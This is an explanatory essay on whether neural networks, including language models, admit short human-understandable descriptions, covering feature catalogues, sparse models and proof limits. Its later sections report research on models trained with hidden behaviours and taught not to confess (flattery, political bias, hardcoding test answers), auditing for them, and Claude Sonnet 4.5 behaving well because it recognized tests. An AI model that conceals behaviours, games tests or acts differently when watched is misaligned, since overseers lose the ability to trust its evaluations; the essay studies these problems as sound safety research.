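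A correct account of how Claude adds is therefore longer than the rule for addition but much shorter than a list of 10,000 answers, because ten possible last digits for each number give only 100 combinations. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude uses the same addition features in other contexts that require adding, so the account covers more than written-out sums.

Ameisen and colleagues could plot the response of every addition feature to all 10,000 sums, which nobody can do for a feature about refusing requests. They had earlier labelled the addition features from examples of text and made many mistakes. For instance, they had thought the "6 plus 9" feature detected sums ending in 5.

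### Networks trained with few connections

Accidental connections would be less of a problem if most weights were exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero.

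They tested these models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where the model uses it. Removing these nodes ruins the model's performance on the task.

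Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should fade in a very long list. The researchers predicted that the model would then close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so someone who understood only this small circuit could predict an error in models nobody had taken apart.

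The circuits are shorter, but each covers one task. The study's main measure of interpretability is the average number of edges per task. Like the active count, it doesn't include the length of the whole. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network and use 9 of them for this task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

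It is hard to tell whether the full description became shorter. A description of a sparse network has to record where the non-zero weights are. If one weight in a thousand is non-zero, this takes about 11.4 bits per non-zero weight. With another 8 bits for its value, each takes 2.4 times as many bits as an 8-bit weight in an ordinary network. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. If computing power is proportional to the total number of weights, zeros included, and both models train on the same amount of text, the number of non-zero weights in the sparse model is between 10% and 100% of the number of weights in the ordinary model. The sparse model's full description could then be from a quarter as long to more than twice as long.

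A sparse network may still be easier to read in full. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Someone could label each weight, and unlike a feature catalogue, the complete list would leave no reconstruction error, because the weights are the network. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and a list of that many would be about as long as the catalogues for Claude.

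The networks this method explains are also ones that nobody would otherwise use. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones, which would rule out building a leading model this way. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. They call these results preliminary.

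### Splitting up the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, leave the network as it is and divide its weights into parts. They treat all the weights as one long list *θ*, and look for components *P*<sub>1</sub> to *P<sub>C</sub>*, each a list of the same length, that add up to it:

$$\theta=\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c$$

A component spread over many neurons and several layers might store the fact that the sky is blue. The network would need that component for text about the sky, but removing it would not change the output on other text.

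Training has three aims. The components must add up to the original weights. On each input, the few components that matter most must reproduce the network's output by themselves. And each component in use should be simple, meaning roughly that it acts on few directions in few layers. The method determines which components matter by using the network's gradients to estimate how much the output would change without each one.

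Braun and colleagues aim for the shortest description of the network's mechanisms on each data point. The part of the loss that rewards simplicity counts only the components in use on that input, so it doesn't directly shorten the whole list. But the components must also add up to the original weights, which restricts the list in a way that a transcoder's features are not restricted. Suppose a layer only rotates its input. A transcoder can keep splitting that rotation into more specific features, each for a particular kind of text. Braun and colleagues argue that their method would find a single component for the rotation, because with more components the sum would no longer match the original weights.

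If they are right, the network itself limits the length of the list. The limit they give is the number of weights, which for GPT-2 is 124 million, far more than the 12 million live features in the largest Claude catalogue. Writing out the list can also take more numbers than writing out the weights. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights contains a million numbers, but splitting it into 1,000 components of the simplest kind takes two million, because each component needs 1,000 numbers for its input and another 1,000 for its output.

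There is little evidence so far about how long the list would be for a real network. The method found the right components, up to a small error, in three toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. One of these computed more functions than it had neurons, and the method still separated them. But it often needed careful tuning, and in the worst case the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a later version by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), also aims to describe a network as a sum of simple parts, few of which matter on any one input.

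### Reusing a circuit

The total number of connections to describe could fall a great deal if many tasks used the same mechanism. Suppose each of 50 tasks needs a circuit of 100 connections, plus 5 connections specific to that task. Describing the tasks separately takes 5,250 connections, but if they all share the same 100-connection circuit, it takes 350.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) starts with one narrow task, writing a sentence of a given length, and identifies a part of the model that counts down to the end. The researchers then searched for other uses of this part without specifying them in advance, and found it at work in many different tasks, including some where the text only implies a length. The countdown represents length and position with the same geometry that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses. Finding the same mechanism in many tasks is unification in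 the philosophers' sense, since a reader who learns the countdown once can apply it to tasks that looked unrelated. However, a countdown is unusually likely to be shared, because many kinds of text have a length to keep to.

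## Arguments that no shorter account exists

However many tasks share mechanisms like the countdown, step 4 of the argument against catalogues denies that a full description of a language model could ever be short enough for a person to grasp. Researchers argued for something like this before catalogues of millions of features existed. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, reason roughly as follows:

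1. People need a compact description of a system to understand it in a meaningful way.
2. A system that performs well in a complicated world has to contain a great deal of information that can't be compressed.
3. So a network trained to perform well in such a world may have no compact description that works.

They offer the conclusion as a conjecture. In their sense, a description that works is something like a high-level program from which people could build the network without training it. That is a demanding standard, since someone could know why Claude answers "Austin" without being able to build Claude.

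Their example for the second premise is balloons. Adults know that balloons consist of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Nobody could derive these facts from more general ones. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, each with its own collection of such facts.

Their other example is board games. A player who follows three rules can't be beaten at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. They roughly estimate that Go has 10<sup>1600</sup> reasonable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each. People have long tried to reduce good Go play to a book of rules, and have mostly failed. However many rules a player learns, learning the ones left out would still improve their game a good deal.

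The number of games is weak evidence, though. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing objects from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last object wins. Ten heaps of up to a million objects give about 10<sup>60</sup> positions, but a player needs only one rule to play perfectly: write the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leave an even number of ones in every column. Even Go has a short perfect strategy, which is to examine every continuation to the end and choose the best, but a program that did this would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. So the claim about Go must be that no account of good play is both short and quick enough to use.

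The computer scientist Rich Sutton wrote in *The Bitter Lesson*, also from 2019, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. But his advice is for people who build AI systems, and his evidence is that methods based on search and learning keep overtaking those based on human knowledge. That is a reason not to write the contents by hand, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can understand them once a system has learned them.

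Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply the argument to current language models in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a kilobyte, about a paragraph of text. If someone could, they argue, a much smaller model might have done the same job. The addition network is consistent with this argument, since it has a short explanation and far more weights than the task needs. But people can learn more than a paragraph. A 500-page textbook contains about a megabyte of text, which is a thousand times more than a kilobyte, though still only a millionth of a terabyte.

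Step 4 could be true of the facts a network has stored but false of its skills or of the mechanisms that use those facts, and the evidence is different for each.

### Stored facts

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a language model can store. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If *p* is the probability that a trained model gives to all *N* of its training strings together, the number of bits it has memorized is

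$$704\,N-(-\log_2 p)$$

The measured memorization ranges from zero bits, for a model that has learned nothing and gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, to all 704*N bits, for a model that predicts every token with certainty.

As the researchers added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights could hold about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Step 4 is true of this model because no code can send random strings in fewer bits, on average, than they contain. A complete account of what the model has learned therefore needs about 25 million bits. This is still less than a quarter of the 110 million bits that its weights take up at 16 bits each.

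The figure depends on the set-up. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight from an experiment with random labels. Morris and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to store the strings.

Ordinary text has patterns, and the same researchers found that models treat it differently. A model memorized particular passages until it was full. When trained on more text, it memorized less about each passage and got better at predicting new ones. One theory they mention is that a full model has to save space by sharing information between examples. Commercial models train on far more text than they can memorize. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens could keep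 only about 0.002 bits per token, so it has to rely mostly on patterns that recur in many passages.

Such a model could still hold up to 3.6 gigabytes of separate facts. Many of them, like the name "tungsten", don't follow from anything else, so the claim that stored facts can't be shortened is probably true. But the reader of an explanation already knows many of these facts. Kolmogorov complexity has a version that allows for this, which Morris and colleagues write as

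$$H^K(x\mid\theta)$$

The conditional complexity of *x* given *θ* is the length of the shortest description of *x* for someone who already has *θ*. Describing balloons to someone who has never heard of them might take pages, but for everyone else the label "balloon" is enough. Nearly every label in a feature catalogue relies on readers already knowing the concept, so a short label isn't enough when the network has learned something readers don't know.

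### Arithmetic by thousands of small rules

Skills ought to be easier to describe briefly than facts, and arithmetic easiest of all, since children learn one short procedure for adding any two numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for such a procedure in Llama 3 8B and three other language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 1,000. To see which parts of the network affected the answer, they replaced the activations of one part at a time with those from a different problem.

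In the second half of Llama's layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to get most answers right. This comes to 3,200 neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations, with some overlap. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is strongly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or within a certain range. Each rule favours many answers, and a correct answer such as 158 wins because several rules favour it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

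A program sorted 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons into types of rule the researchers had defined. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on the problems that type applied to, and fell less on other problems. In Pythia 6.9B, another of the four models, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer for each problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

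There are about 500,000 sums in which both numbers and the answer are at most 1,000. A list of 3,200 rules is therefore much shorter than a table of answers but much longer than the procedure children learn. The procedure would also predict that Llama never makes mistakes, but it does. Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama answered wrongly, the relevant rules were active but gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules.

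This is good evidence that Llama doesn't add the way people do, but it doesn't show that 3,200 rules is the shortest correct account. The researchers examined neurons one at a time and decided in advance which patterns to look for, and they acknowledge that their types reflect human ideas. In the networks that add modulo a number, a single formula covers hundreds of neurons, and nobody would have noticed it by labelling each neuron. Other researchers have reported that language models use waves for ordinary addition too, though Nikankin and colleagues consider that only part of the mechanism. The result may also depend on how numbers are split into tokens, since Llama receives 226 as one token and the procedure children learn works on separate digits.

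### Chess ideas without names

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn a skill that no book contains. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network represents many concepts that people use, although it was trained without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network that people don't use.

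"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a sparse direction in AlphaZero's activations that separated them. The paper kept a direction only if positions that exemplified it could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to play better in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the directions. The paper then removed 27 percent of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them at least as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

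Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' overall score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent, with scores rising on eight concepts, staying the same on three and falling on two. The sample is tiny, and there is no comparison group because all four players received the teaching. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

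In one puzzle, AlphaZero, playing White, attacks with a bishop, waits for Black to push a pawn in reply, and then retreats the bishop to the square where one grandmaster would have put it immediately. It later sacrifices its queen, which leaves White better off only because Black has pushed that pawn. A grandmaster can understand this from a few lines of moves, but those lines would mean almost nothing to a beginner. Whether such a short explanation is useful therefore depends on what the reader already knows.

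Nobody gave the grandmasters a written description of any concept. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what two of the puzzles for the same concept have in common. If the players learned the concept, they learned it the way people learn to recognize a face, and may be no better able to explain it than AlphaZero is. On an ability view, they would then understand something new about chess. But part of the skill would only have moved from an artificial network into a brain, and nobody has found a short statement of it.

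### A common format inside Claude

A network could hold millions of facts and thousands of small rules and still use them all through the same few mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and understand. This hypothesis holds for the addition network, but for the models that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings, it holds only if a list of the strings counts as an explanation.

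*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, presents evidence of shared machinery in a large language model. The work draws on a neuroscience theory that most of what the brain does is unconscious and happens in many specialized processes, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. The researchers looked for something that plays a similar role in Claude, and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

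They measured how a small change to the activations *h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>* at layer *ℓ* and token *t* would affect the final layer at that token and every later one. They then averaged over a thousand passages:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying this matrix by the weights that Claude uses to choose words gives one direction for every token in its vocabulary. The direction for "soccer", averaged over many contexts, is the one that makes Claude most disposed to say "soccer" now or later. Each direction is therefore labelled by its token, so nobody has to guess a label from examples.

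About 25 of these directions are active at once. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the direction for "soccer" was active before it answered, and replacing it with the one for "rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". When they asked it to copy a sentence while silently working out 3² − 2, "nine" was active in the middle layers and "seven" in later layers, though Claude wrote neither.

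They also split Claude's representation of various concepts into the part made of these directions and the remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variance. But when they used it to replace one concept with another, the new concept became one of Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they used the remainder. These directions also connect with the weights of earlier and later layers more widely than other directions do, which suggests that many parts of the network read and write in this format.

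Catalogues lack this kind of global regularity. One formula per layer covers the whole vocabulary, and a reader who knows what the format is for can apply it to any prompt. But the format accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations. When the researchers suppress it, Claude can still parse text and write fluently, though it struggles with complex reasoning. Most of what Claude does therefore happens outside the format, including whatever turns "nine" into "seven". Except in some extensions, the method also finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and coherent content appears only after the early layers.

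Independent confirmation is limited so far. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, describe the Anthropic team's discovery as a set of reportable representations in a band of intermediate layers (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). They corresponded with the team while writing their commentary, and the team revised its report partly in response to their questions.

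### What anyone could prove

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers might look for a proof that nobody can meaningfully understand a network trained on a complex task. An obvious approach would be to prove that the network's weights have no short description.

A simple count shows that most long strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−10</sup> descriptions that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a description. But trained weights are not chosen at random from all strings. Training selects weights that predict text well, and such weights could have a great deal of structure.

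The proof would therefore have to be about a particular string, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that such proofs are nearly always impossible. Suppose some set of axioms let us prove, for a particular string, that no program shorter than a million bits prints it. We could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs from those axioms, stops at the first one that establishes this for some string, and prints that string. The program needs a method for checking proofs, which might take 100,000 bits, and the number one million, which takes about 20:

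$$100{,}000+\log_2 1{,}000{,}000\approx 100{,}020$$

So a program of about 100,020 bits would print a string that supposedly needs at least a million bits, which is a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove such a statement about any string. The limit is roughly the length of the program that checks the proofs, probably some kilobytes for the axioms mathematicians normally use. GPT-2's weights take about a billion bits at 8 bits each. Even if they have no description shorter than a megabyte, nobody could prove that from those axioms.

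Chaitin's theorem is about all possible programs, but we can prove much more about a restricted language for descriptions. A decision tree, for example, checks one yes-or-no condition at a time and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Suppose each condition concerns a single bit and the tree computes whether 20 bits contain an odd number of ones. Every branch must check all 20 bits, because changing any bit it skipped would change the correct answer. The tree therefore needs 2<sup>20</sup> branches, more than a million.

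But "count the ones and see whether the total is odd" describes the same parity function in a richer language. Similarly, a single angle can describe a circle exactly, but no finite list of features can if only one may be active at a time. A proof that catalogues of a given kind must be long would be useful, but it wouldn't rule out a short account of another kind. Ruling out every account a person could use would require an exact definition of what people can use, and nobody has one.

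### A short program and a long table

Step 4 looks less damaging if all the length comes from facts, since people can manage a huge vocabulary as long as the grammar is short. Lillicrap and Kording propose similarly dividing an account of the brain into compact principles and data that can't be compressed. If a language model were like this, a person could learn the principles and look up the data.

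However, nobody has separated a large language model in this way. A dictionary can gain a word without changing the grammar, but a network's weights both store the facts and do the processing. The arithmetic results also suggest that a good deal of what a model learns is neither a fact about the world nor a general procedure. For example, one neuron used in subtraction favours answers from 150 to 180. If most skills consist of thousands of such narrow rules, the table would contain much of the processing, and someone who knew only the short program could predict little of what the model does.

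Lillicrap and Kording also use "principles" to mean the network's architecture and learning rule, whereas this reply depends on a mechanism that retrieves facts the network has already learned.

### The gas and the weather

An account can also be short because it leaves things out. Temperature, pressure and a few other quantities are enough to predict how a gas will behave, although nobody can list the position of every molecule in it. Some neuroscientists hope for a similar description of the brain, at a level between single cells and behaviour.

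Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy between a brain and a gas fails. The atoms in a gas are all alike, so exchanging two of them changes nothing, and they soon lose any trace of where they have been. But each cell in a brain may be unique, and its state may depend on the animal's early experiences. Lillicrap and Kording also argue, from their second premise, that a compact model can't work in a domain where the world itself has no compact description. They accept that a rough model might be useful for some purposes, such as predicting eye movements.

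The objection about atoms also applies to artificial networks, where exchanging two weights usually changes something. Whether the other objection holds depends on what the account is for. A model needs facts about balloons to recognize them, but a person who wants to know whether Claude will refuse a dangerous request may not need any of those facts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more hopeful about rough accounts. They point out that meteorologists don't track molecules, and argue that researchers should likewise start from large patterns of activity across many neurons. They say they have used such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack. But they argue against detailed explanations because compression loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where many of the dangers arise. A rough account loses them too. A short description of honesty in a model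 might be right on nearly every prompt but fail on one designed to get around it.

### The training recipe

Lillicrap and Kording prefer to explain a network by the recipe that produces it, which is short and leaves out very little of how the network came about. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize images, and students understand those lines. Anyone who has the recipe can also change the loss or the architecture and train a better network, while someone who has only the weights can do little with them beyond the task the network already performs. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns before they ask how it works.

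The recipe is short only if it leaves out the training data, as they do on the grounds that nobody can communicate it. By Morris and colleagues' figures, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 32 gigabytes and its training text about 7 terabytes, more than 200 times as much. A recipe that included everything needed to regenerate the network would be far longer than the network itself.

Even with the data, the training recipe is mainly useful for answering questions about training, such as whether a network would be less accurate about balloons if its data had never mentioned them. To find out which prompts would cause errors, someone would still have to train the network and study its weights.

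## Which questions a catalogue can answer

A feature catalogue, like a training recipe, is useful for some questions about a network and not for others. People ask at least three kinds:

- Why did the network give this output? To answer, you need the features that were active on that input and some idea of how they affected each other.
- What would happen if this feature were stronger or weaker? You have to change the feature and see what the network does.
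- Does the network ever do a particular thing, such as deceive its users? One example is enough for a yes. For a no, you need a claim that holds for every input.

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. Claude claimed that it had, though it can't do this. A feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before the reply. That activity alone didn't show whether the feature influenced the false claim, because a feature can respond reliably to something and have no effect on what the network does next. So the researchers set the feature to twice its highest observed value. Claude then gave the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. This shows that the feature can affect the answer, but strengthening it made Claude more honest, so it probably didn't produce the false claim.

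*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested a feature labelled as representing errors in computer code. Forcing the feature on for correct code led Claude to make up an error message. Forcing it far below zero for code with a bug led Claude to predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. Both results fit the label. However, such experiments usually needed values outside the range that features reach on ordinary text, so they show less about what a feature does at its normal strength.

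In both experiments, the researchers needed catalogue entries only for the features they were studying, so it made no difference how many others were missing.

### Safety by listing every feature

In 2022, before anyone had made a catalogue for a large model, some interpretability researchers hoped that a complete one would let them show that a network never does certain things. Ordinary testing can't show this, because it covers only some of the possible inputs. But if a network does everything through features, and someone can list them all, they can check the whole list. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, calls this plan "enumerative safety" and thinks many people were excited about sparse autoencoders because they seemed a step towards it.

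In its simplest form, the reasoning would go like this:

1. The catalogue lists all of the network's features.
2. No feature on the list is for deceiving users.
3. So the network has no feature for deceiving users.
4. A network can't deceive users without such a feature.
5. So this network never deceives its users.

Premise 2 is unrealistic. A model that predicts novels and news reports has to represent deception, and Claude 3 Sonnet has features for secrecy, treacherous turns and biding one's time. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A more careful premise would be that the deception features play no part in the circuits that produce Claude's answers. To show that, you would need to know how the features connect as well as what they are, and attribution graphs show the connections for only one prompt at a time.

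Premise 1 is false for every existing catalogue of a large model. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet has no feature for about 40 percent of the London boroughs, and a concept that occurs less than about once in 12 million tokens is more likely to be missing than present. If a network misbehaved only when it read a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens, then by the same relationship a catalogue would need about a billion live features before it was likely to include that phrase. Templeton and colleagues also trained their catalogues on text that contained none of the formatted conversations in which people use Claude, so a feature that matters mainly in those conversations could be rare in that text and easy to miss.

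The reconstruction error leaves another gap. The activations *x* are the sum of what the catalogue rebuilds and a remainder *r*:

$$x=\hat{x}+r$$

The later layers of the network receive both parts. If a direction used for deception lies in *r*, those layers can act on it even though no catalogue entry reflects it. When Templeton and colleagues change a feature, they change *x̂* but not *r*, so switching off every listed deception feature would leave that direction in place. You could remove *r* as well, but the network would then work much worse, and you couldn't tell whether the deception had stopped because you had removed the direction or because you had damaged the network. A better catalogue would have a smaller remainder, but a small share of the variance can matter a great deal, as it does in Claude's shared format for words.

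A feature in the catalogue can still fail to activate when it should, as the feature for words starting with S does on "short". A deception feature could similarly be inactive in cases that a narrower feature covers, and the narrower feature's label might not mention deception. Such absorption is more common in larger catalogues, so enlarging the catalogue to repair premise 1 would make this problem worse.

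Premise 4 is also doubtful, because a network can represent something through a combination of features. For example, it might mislead a user by combining features that represent what the user believes with features that represent what the user wants to hear, and neither kind looks suspicious by itself.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

A catalogue may help someone find bad behaviour even if it can't rule it out. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then ask people who don't know what it is to investigate. In a game Anthropic researchers ran in 2025, the model's hidden aim was to get high scores from its training process in ways its developers hadn't intended. Three of the four teams discovered this.

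At first, sparse autoencoders seemed to be among the best tools for the task. But Marks, who worked on the game, says that searching the training data by meaning turned out to work well too. He takes this mainly as a sign that people need interpretability less often than he had thought.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. The behaviours included flattering users and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

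Some of these tools gave the agent information from inside the model. For the sparse autoencoder, the researchers ran the model on 50 general questions and listed the 50 strongest features on each token. They then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme, since those were probably noise.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It had a second AI model write many fragments of text for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format, and did not look inside the target. The sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any type of model.

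The sparse autoencoder did help in one case. Some of the models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when someone brought up specific laws. On one of these models, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with the sparse autoencoder, which showed it features for AI governance and criticism of government. Other tools did better, including the text fragments, with which the agent succeeded 15 times.

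Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The list of features included one for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent could learn from the label what the model was representing, but not how it would behave.

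A third type of model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped, perhaps because 50 general questions don't involve anyone from Anthropic. A catalogue shows which features are active on chosen inputs, and the difficulty here was choosing the right input. The agent instead found the behaviour with a tool that made the model write the user's messages, because it generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

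Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a more capable agent might make better use of the same information. They also say that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours would help with natural ones. An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour. On the hardest type of model, the average success rate across all tools was 22 percent. Someone who thought such a model was equally likely to have a hidden behaviour or not should still put the chance at about 44 percent after one failed attempt.

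### Google DeepMind's change of course

Detecting harmful requests is a narrower task than finding an unknown behaviour, because researchers know what they are looking for. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features could help detect such requests, including in kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. The standard method is a linear probe, which computes a single score as a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers fit the weights to examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

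The alternative was to fit a probe to a small number of features from a catalogue. The team had predicted that a detector built from a few meaningful features would work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. It did worse than the ordinary probe, which takes very little compute. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

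Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Simple methods without sparse autoencoders did about as well at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, two uses for which sparse autoencoders had at first looked promising. Their informal summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that a catalogue's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful it is. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who heads the DeepMind team, worked on both.

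Marks objects that this kind of test is a poor measure of a catalogue's quality. Even a catalogue that divided the activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing, might not beat an ordinary probe, because the features' strengths come from the activations and can't contain any information that the activations lack. One commenter in the same discussion suggests that the model's own concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one in the researchers' examples. A good catalogue would then contain the model's version, which would be the right one for predicting what the model will do but wouldn't quite match those examples.

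Nanda replied that he would have been content if the features had done almost as well as the probe, but that such a large gap suggests the catalogue lacks the right concepts. He also said this experiment was only one reason he changed his mind. Catalogues had failed several other practical tests and turned out to have many problems, such as absorption and missing features. If they were as good as people had hoped, he argued, it shouldn't be so hard to find a use for them. He does think they are good for discovery, meaning that they suggest hypotheses for researchers to test in other ways.

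Later that year, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would work directly on safety problems and judge its methods by how well they did on practical tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between the number of active features and reconstruction error. Looking back, it couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would make possible.

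The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of bad behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate rose to about 8 percent when the researchers subtracted from the activations a direction that represented awareness of being tested. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that this simple change worked better than more complex methods.

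This causal test needed only one well-chosen direction. The researchers learned that the earlier result of zero was misleading, which is useful to know before releasing a model. They could not conclude that 8 percent was the true rate, because the change removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested.

A summary of Robert Wiblin's podcast interview with Nanda describes a similarly modest aim of picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time and letting other methods fill the gaps. Marks goes further and doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a vague version. He sees most of the value in changing how a network reaches its answers when no suitable data exist for doing so. In his example, a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies but relies partly on gender. Someone can read the labels of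 the features it uses and switch off the ones about gender, without examples that separate gender from profession. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well here, so the task was easier than he had thought.

### A proof about every input

None of these tests proves that a network never does something. Gross and colleagues use their small networks, which pick the largest of four numbers, to show how understanding a network can help prove a claim about all its inputs. The most direct proof is to run the network on every input. This requires no understanding, but the time it takes grows very fast as the inputs get longer.

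The researchers looked inside the networks and found that each one gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, and copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 50, 48, 12 and 7, then 50 gets about 92 percent of the attention, and the network outputs 50.

Someone who knows this structure can skip checking most of the inputs. The attention part of each answer's score is a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network toward a wrong answer more than the worst of them would alone. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs that use the same numbers, such as 50, 48, 48, 7 and 50, 12, 12, 7, it is also right on 50, 48, 12, 7. The proof that guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes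 the worst about their order instead of checking each order separately, which leaves fewer than 200,000 cases.

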